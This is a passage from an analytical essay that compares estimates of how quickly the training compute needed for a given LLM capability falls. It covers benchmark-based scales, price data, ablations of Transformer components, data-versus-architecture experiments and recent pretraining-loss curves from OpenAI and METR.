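The objection does show that the formula can't be trusted to within a factor of a few. But it doesn't make 13% a year believable, because simple comparisons between models give much higher rates without the formula. The Epoch AI article notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The article estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, based on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among older GPT models.

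*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026 that is sceptical of fast estimates, gives another example. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost OpenAI about $43,000. Nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. The essay attributes about sixfold of that to cheaper hardware and, as a guess, another 2.5-fold to better use of the hardware. The remaining reduction is 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year. GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast the compute needed for a recent capability falls.

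### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A model's loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether it can write software or solve a hard mathematics problem. Benchmarks for these abilities exist, but most become too easy within a year or two, which is too short to measure a trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one long scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and that

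score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still have comparable values of C if other models link their tests. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

To estimate efficiency from capability, they used C = k × ln F + b. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four model sizes. Models in one family share the same methods and data, so differences between labs can't distort k, which largely answers Whitfill's objection at this step. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

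The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold fall in compute, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Including the statistical error for each family, the fall could be anywhere from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

They also tried several other methods on the same collection of models:

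| Method | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models (main result) | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3–40 |
| As the main result, with distilled models included | 5-fold | 2–40 |
| k from all models together, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1–6.5 |
| k from all models together, most efficient models | 3.5-fold | 2.6–4.8 |
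| Regression on compute and date together | 20-fold | 7–40 |
| Lines through the cheapest models | 10-fold (median) | 2–400 |

The estimates of about 3 and 20 differ mostly because they divide progress differently between compute and better methods. Newer models tend to have both. Estimating k from all models while ignoring their dates attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute, so k comes out too high and the rate too low. Adding the date to the regression attributes some of the gains to the date, but since compute and date rise together, the data can't determine how much. This is a good reason to prefer the estimate from model families, even though it uses few models.

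### Sixteen or sixty?

Ho and colleagues put the lines through the models that used the least compute in an appendix because they considered these lines less reliable. MIRI's analysis, published the same month, uses this as its main method. Scher argues that it is more intuitive and draws on more models than the twelve used to estimate k.

Scher used models from 2023 to 2025, with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60 in the paper's title.

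The lines fall at very different rates. The line for scores of 50 or more falls only 2.1-fold a year, while the line for 45 or more falls 30,000-fold. The weighted average excludes the lines from 50 up because they contain too few models, but it gives substantial weight to the 45-point line. Without that line it would be about 25-fold, so the median is the safer of the two headline numbers.

One critic argued that the high result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers were thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. If a line begins with such a model, the next developer to reach the same score will seem to have made a breakthrough, even if it used ordinary methods. Grok 3 starts the 45-point line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but a week is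 too short to invent a tenfold improvement.

Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but noted that this was still a large drop from removing what was probably one influential model. Even without Grok 3, the 45-point line is extremely steep, partly because it covers only seven months. Ho and colleagues give an extreme example of extrapolating from a short period. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

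A related problem, which is harder to fix, is that the method needs a compute estimate for every model, and many closed models don't have one. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and plausibly with less compute, but it isn't in the data. If it were, the line would start lower and fall more slowly. Errors in the estimates matter too, because picking the model with the least compute at each date tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold a year because of a few wrong entries in the database.

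The critic suggested separate rates for catching up with inefficient leaders such as Grok and with efficient ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. This seems right for measuring how much methods have improved. The distinction matters less to someone worried about a dangerous capability spreading, because the compute needed to reproduce that capability falls whether or not the first model to have it was inefficient.

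The two sides disagreed less than their arguments suggested. Scher's overall estimate, which takes other studies into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Both made a forecast for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025. Scher expected the least compute needed to match its score to fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

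### Prices for running a model

A separate line of evidence comes from what customers pay. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out how much it cost to run models on three benchmarks, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price per token on offer, and fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

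The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are hardest to see. At a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The main results leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On problems in the style of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the estimate is 4.7-fold a year, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen.

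Part of this fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, and perhaps from sellers cutting their profit margins, rather than from better algorithms. To reduce the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models alone, since any company can offer these and competition should keep prices close to costs. Prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics questions. Adjusting for cheaper hardware leaves a fall of about threefold a year.

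Earlier studies had found prices falling by a factor of up to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference partly to measuring the price of whole tasks instead of single tokens. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer, because it writes many more tokens.

The fall was also very uneven. Models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores became 31 times cheaper per year, while those in the lowest range became only 1.7 times cheaper. Estimates of the rate of fall are therefore likely to be higher when based on abilities that have only just appeared than when based on older ones.

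The threefold figure does not support the threefold fall in pretraining compute, because it describes the cost of running models in 2024 and 2025, not the compute needed to train them from 2012 to 2023. Training a smaller model for longer even raises training compute while lowering the cost of running the model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point and treats the match as a coincidence.

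### Models tuned to the test

Every estimate based on benchmarks could overstate how fast the compute needed falls if developers tune their models to do well on those tests. A new model might then match an older one's score with a tenth of the compute and still be worse at other tasks. Test questions can also leak into training data, which helps newer models more.

Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which a leading lab had published a score with those on which none had. If labs tune their models to the tests they advertise, models should look more capable on the first group. They looked more capable by 0.12 units on average, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier, but a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p-values averaged 0.22).

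The result is mildly reassuring, but it rests on 19 benchmarks, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. A small difference in capability also corresponds to a fairly large difference in compute. With a k of 0.168, a difference of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of e^(0.12 / 0.168), or about two. If tuning added this much to the newest models' measured capability and nothing to the oldest models', it would explain a twofold reduction in compute over the whole period, but not a tenfold reduction every year.

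The choice of benchmark matters even without tuning. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to recent tests that require a model to use tools and act over many steps. Few developers trained for such tasks in 2023, so older models do badly on them, and a little training in the right skill looks like a large gain in efficiency. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates from different tests and finds that most of those for text prediction, MMLU and GPQA fall between 2.5- and 3.5-fold a year. Its author's best guess is about 6.3-fold.

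### Comparing the estimates

The table compares the main estimates. Two come from the Epoch AI article: one from a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and Anson Ho's own best guess.

| Estimate | What falls | Models from | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Training compute for image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute for text prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
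| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining compute | – | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Price of running a model, algorithms only | 2024–2025 | 3 | 1.4–7.9 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute across 38 benchmarks | Up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), 2026 | All training compute | – | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI (Aaron Scher), 2025 | Least training compute, index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60; overall guess 20 | 2–200 (80%) |

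Post-training helps explain much of the pattern. The 2024 study measures how well models predict text, so it misses the gains from post-training, which can be large. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic has informally suggested a gain of threefold a year from post-training in general, without giving its reasons. If that were right and multiplied with a threefold yearly gain in pretraining, the total would be ninefold a year.

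The newer studies have the opposite problem, because they measure the abilities of finished models but mostly count only the compute used for pretraining. Developers publish little about the rest. Scher thinks post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the great majority of the models in the data. That may be fair for models up to 2025, but Grok 4 already used much more than that. When a developer moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, a study that counts only pretraining will record the change as a gain in efficiency. Distillation has the same effect, because the count leaves out the compute used for the larger model.

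Reasoning is a further complication because it lets a developer replace training compute with compute at run time. Scher does not consider this a serious problem for judging dangers, since running a model on a single task is usually cheap. In one study, each working cyberattack that a model developed cost about $24, though a project that needs thousands of agents would cost far more.

Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho presents it as a personal judgement that might change from day to day. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has data that outsiders lack, guessed about fourfold a year. But Amodei may have been counting something slightly different, such as work that keeps larger clusters running efficiently, which outsiders would record as more compute.

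Tenfold a year is a reasonable central figure for catch-up progress on recent capabilities, and threefold a year is reasonable for pretraining alone. Neither figure is precise. A thousandfold reduction would take ten years at the low end of Ho's interval and 21 months at the high end. Almost all the data predates 2026, and efficiency gains may have sped up since.

This uncertainty also affects other questions about AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

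Better data would improve these estimates more than better formulas would. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the compute and methods themselves, as Hernandez and Brown did in 2020, though repeating this with models near the frontier would be very expensive. Developers could also publish more data. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released charts showing how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time, and Kaplan notes that labs rarely share such data. But researchers can't calculate the rate of efficiency progress from a chart of loss against time unless the developer also says how much compute each model took.

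## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and do small training runs share in them?

Estimates of efficiency gains, such as threefold or tenfold a year, are averages over many models, most of them from organisations with plenty of compute. They apply to somebody with a few gaming cards only if the same improvements also work in small training runs. The evidence so far suggests that better model designs help large runs far more than small ones, while better training data helps small runs at least as much as large ones.

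### Undoing one improvement at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to trace the gains to particular inventions. (Hans Gundlach also led the study of falling prices.) The team started from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the inventions that could account for it.

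Their first method was ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They took a modern language model with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped single components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
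| AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | The 2017 encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU, an earlier one | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler rescaling formula | The standard formula | 1.09-fold |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the updates during training | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

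These savings don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four components together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the results of reverting each one separately gives 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

The complete modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than a good design from before 2017. The team could not easily test some other improvements, but published estimates put the savings at about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

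### Two gains that grow with scale

The older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which relates each token directly to the tokens before it. Nearly all large language models are now Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

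L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on this text, and α describes how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the paper, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the lines to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. A Transformer with 2017 components had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so later component changes seem to help about equally at every scale.

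The other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Two years later DeepMind researchers, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate.

For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these results:

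| Recommendation | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 41 billion | 40 billion | 2.23 |
| Chinchilla | 5 billion | 320 billion | 2.14 |

Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data reaches a loss of 2.23 with about 3.4 times less compute than the split recommended in 2020. The saving is only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, where the two recommendations nearly agree, but about 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP. These figures are upper limits on what developers gained, because nobody knows how many followed the 2020 advice.

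A later revision of the paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute it gives for a typical notable model of 2023. This is the product of a 352-fold gain from the move to Transformers, 3.7-fold from the rebalancing and 2.6-fold from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the first two account for 88% of the gain.

The estimated total has changed a lot between versions. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 6,930-fold in an abstract for a 2026 conference. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes has been steadier. It was 91% in the first version, according to the team's own summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

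Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already found a similar pattern. They sorted improvements by whether they should need large scale, then tried them on a small model. Those expected to need large scale did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale.

### Why a steeper line looks like steady progress

On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase in compute, an old method gives a rising straight line. If a new method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, its line is parallel to the first and to the left of it. The horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain.

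If the new method scales better, its line is steeper. The two lines start close together on the left and spread apart towards the right, so the gain depends on how much compute a developer uses. Suppose the gain is 10-fold at 10^20 FLOP and grows 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that one developer enlarges its runs tenfold every two years, another stays at 10^20 FLOP, and nobody invents anything further.

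| Years since the invention | Growing developer's run | Its gain over the old method | Gain of the developer that stays at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^21 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 63 | 10 |
| 6 | 10^23 | 156 | 10 |

The growing developer's models show progress of 58% a year when compared with the old method, but none when compared with the new one. Gundlach and colleagues find the same contradiction in their own estimates. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers.

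The small developer in the table received one large gain and no others. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) gives the equivalent gains from the paper's first version as 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, but 155-fold if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, which small developers have had since 2017. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the whole gain at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they expect from a decade of better hardware.

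This may explain part of Ho and colleagues' threefold rate, since their data include models from before and after the Transformer. But their method may not make this error. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the data contain many models from after 2018 that differ in date and compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should in principle detect no progress. In practice, compute and date rise together so closely that the fit separates their effects poorly.

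The explanation works less well for the faster estimates. Scher compared models that reached the same score between 2023 and 2025, and practically all of them were Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain a 16-fold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score.

### How far the experiments reach

The scaling experiments covered roughly 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17. An RTX 5090 at 40% utilisation performs 10^18 FLOP in a little over three hours. Reaching 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating the fitted lines by at least five orders of magnitude, so small errors in α produce very large errors in the total. If the true difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total of 3,360 could be anything from 485 to 35,860.

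The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. The finding that Transformers scale better is still fairly safe, because earlier work on speech models found the same.

Gundlach and colleagues' treatment of mixture-of-experts designs probably errs in the opposite direction. They assume a constant 2-fold saving, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold saving at 10^20. In both studies, the saving grew with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derived a saving of 3-fold to 6-fold from a third study, depending on how few of the parameters are active. A single RTX 5090 could do 10^20 FLOP in two weeks, so small developers may be able to get some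 of this saving even though it grows with scale.

The team ran no experiments on data or post-training, the two largest omissions, and its account stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to favour large models too, because a model that almost never solves a problem produces few successes to reinforce. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

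### Better data

Data is the main alternative explanation. Anson Ho points out in an article for Epoch AI that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But both models are Transformers, and the differences in their design look far too small to explain a gain that large.

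Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early models learned from largely unfiltered web pages, while newer ones learn from carefully selected text, exercises written by other models, and examples written by paid experts. Much of this data is close to the tasks that benchmarks test. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, though their designs are almost the same. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from AI labs.

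Millidge wrote from experience and admitted to having no detailed evidence. Loss-based studies can't settle the question either, as one of Gundlach's co-authors said in the LessWrong discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. The co-author explained that their paper measures loss on a fixed body of text, that better training data may hardly affect this loss, and that they make no claim about what improved performance on real tasks.

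Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) did roughly that in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

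These gains overlapped as well. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, far less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in the compute needed takes about 15 years.

The result depends on the choice of tests. One newer dataset, rich in scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 one, probably because the benchmarks are mostly simple questions in ordinary English. Patel and Han also left out synthetic data and material from paid experts, which are central to Millidge's argument. Their figure for data could therefore easily be too low for what the leading labs do.

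Small runs may gain more from cleaner data than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one can learn from it without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Forethought cites a study which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Filtering can still help as runs grow, however. At 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, a study cited by Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 10-fold saving to one carefully filtered dataset, though most older web datasets were within 3-fold of one another.

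Ho believes data and scale both matter, but finds neither explanation fully convincing. Ho thinks data better explains recent progress, because models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes divides progress into five parts:

- Apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning method have saved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
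- Other inventions let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes considers them very important but has no figure for them.
- Engineers fit each training run to its hardware. This saves money, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't exceed 100% utilisation.
- Better data, in which Byrnes includes distillation, also saves compute, by an unknown amount.
- Reinforcement learning, reasoning and the ability to handle images change what a model can do, and Byrnes doesn't count them as efficiency.

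Byrnes checks the breakdown against nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2. Of the 40-fold gain that remains after hardware and hardware-specific tuning are excluded, Byrnes guesses that 5-fold came from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Patel and Han's later experiment gave a similar split.

A reader replied that open models show larger gains than this. The reader argued that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six improvements, while the published designs of recent Chinese models contain dozens, including a training method called Muon that roughly halves the compute needed by itself. The reader also compared three families of models trained without distillation, and reported that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute.

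Byrnes accepted some of this and raised the estimate for learning methods from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. But the comparison with Gopher is weak evidence of better algorithms. Gopher's training data included about twenty times as much text from books as the others had, so data could explain its lead. Gopher is also the oldest of the three, so two years of progress can't explain why it was better. The example does show that published methods can be far behind those of a leading lab, which matters to anyone who has to rely on them.

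Byrnes's last category may matter most. If reinforcement learning lets a small model solve problems that previously required a much larger one, it has reduced the compute needed for that ability. The compute needed for a useful skill can therefore fall quickly even if the figure for the core learning method is low.

### Small models have improved quickly anyway

Benchmark results seem at first to contradict the idea that small runs gain little. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Neil Thompson also co-wrote the paper on LSTMs and Transformers.

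They separated the effects of compute, date, developer and factors specific to each model. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Better methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given level of performance 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. The 80–90% figure is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's statement that better algorithms have driven most recent growth in capabilities. It may be too high, because the compute used for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, or the balance may have changed after the data ended.

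Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The smallest amount of compute that a major developer used to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. One RTX 5090 could perform 10^21.4 FLOP in about a year. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

In the two MIT papers, Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a better design lowers a small model's loss on ordinary text, while Mertens and colleagues measured scores on a benchmark. Suitable data can greatly raise a small model's benchmark scores, and Mertens and colleagues did not count the compute used for any larger model that the small model was distilled from. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

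Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varies widely within one company. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and date. Some of the apparent fall in the compute needed therefore reflects unusually specialised or well-tuned models.

For somebody with little hardware, the rate of progress depends on access to other people's work. A person who trains from scratch on public, human-written text should probably expect the computing power needed for a given result to fall about 1.5- to 2-fold a year. If they can train on the outputs of much larger models, the rate on a particular skill could be closer to the six- or sevenfold a year implied by Mertens and colleagues' 50-fold fall, but only while somebody else keeps training the larger models.

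## Are efficiency gains speeding up, and does finding them take large data centres?

Almost all the estimates so far come from models released before 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss fell slowly for about three years and has dropped steeply since early 2026. If better methods caused the steep drop, the compute needed for a given ability may now be falling much faster than tenfold a year.

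### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

To calculate loss, a researcher runs a model over a test text and records the probability p that it gave to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. The value of −ln p is 0.69 for a token given a probability of 50%, 2.3 for one given 10%, and 0 for one given 100%. Perplexity is e^loss, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if two tokens were equally likely. OpenAI's test text was code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

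METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in less than six months as it did in the previous three years.

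A fall in loss can come from more compute as well as from better methods. To separate the two, write ΔL for the fall in loss, s for the fall that a tenfold increase in compute brings when the methods stay the same, and g for the growth in training compute. Then

efficiency gain = 10^(ΔL / s) / g

OpenAI's curve gives only ΔL. Cotra and colleagues discuss what other data would help, and the formula shows why s and g matter so much.

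Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) makes the same conversion with the compute known. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, trained a series of models, each with about ten times as much compute as the last, and plotted loss against compute. It then found where its loss equalled that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Magic needed 48 times less compute than DeepSeek to reach the same loss on private computer code, 45 times less on recent research papers, 21 times less on mathematics papers and 127 times less on worked solutions to mathematics problems. A rate calculated from one company's code may therefore be badly wrong for other abilities.

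Magic's results also give a rough idea of s. On code, its loss fell by 0.024 bits per byte with the first tenfold increase in compute, 0.020 with the second and 0.008 with the third. If a token is about four bytes long, each of the first two falls is roughly 0.06 in OpenAI's units. A fall of 0.156 a year amounts to a 400-fold yearly increase in effective compute if s is 0.06, or a 20-fold increase if s is 0.12. If OpenAI's pretraining runs also grew tenfold in that year, better methods would account for a 40-fold gain in the first case and a twofold gain in the second. Using Magic's third step for s would imply a ten-million-fold yearly increase in effective compute, which is absurd. Nobody knows how low loss can go, and near the floor even a small fall takes a great deal of compute.

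### Reasons to doubt the sevenfold figure

The steep part of the curve may include work that OpenAI had saved up. In *gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. If the company then applied its accumulated ideas and unused compute within a few months, loss would fall steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace of research. Since 2022, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year, a little under twice the old rate.

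The measurement may also be unreliable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the test text was small, as OpenAI admits, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. The change might hide some progress in 2024, but it came too early to explain a bend in 2026. Magic avoids the problem by measuring loss per byte.

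Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and reasoning. GPT-4o and o3 also have about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given loss still rises about half as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Capability gains at the same loss are one drawback of proposals to limit AI development by loss.

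The reverse also seems to happen, with loss improving faster than measured capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend while two indices of capability do not. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens, though it says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. If the indices are right, the rate of improvement in loss has increased sevenfold without a comparable increase in how quickly finished models become more capable.

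### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR had earlier examined finished models at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It measured progress with Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. The central estimate was that progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*). The estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when models from other labs were included.

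These factors look small beside the changes in compute discussed so far because they describe points on a capability scale. On scales like the one Ho and colleagues built in 2025, each extra point multiplies the compute needed by the same amount. If training compute stays flat, gaining twice as many points a year therefore means squaring the old yearly efficiency gain. The table applies this to Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. It assumes that Anthropic's efficiency used to improve at that rate and that each extra point on Anthropic's index also multiplies the compute needed by a constant amount.

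| Speed-up in benchmark progress | Implied yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|
| None | 6-fold |
| 1.1-fold (lowest estimate) | 7-fold |
| 1.4-fold (including other labs' models) | 12-fold |
| 1.9-fold (central estimate) | 30-fold |
| 2.9-fold (highest estimate) | 180-fold |

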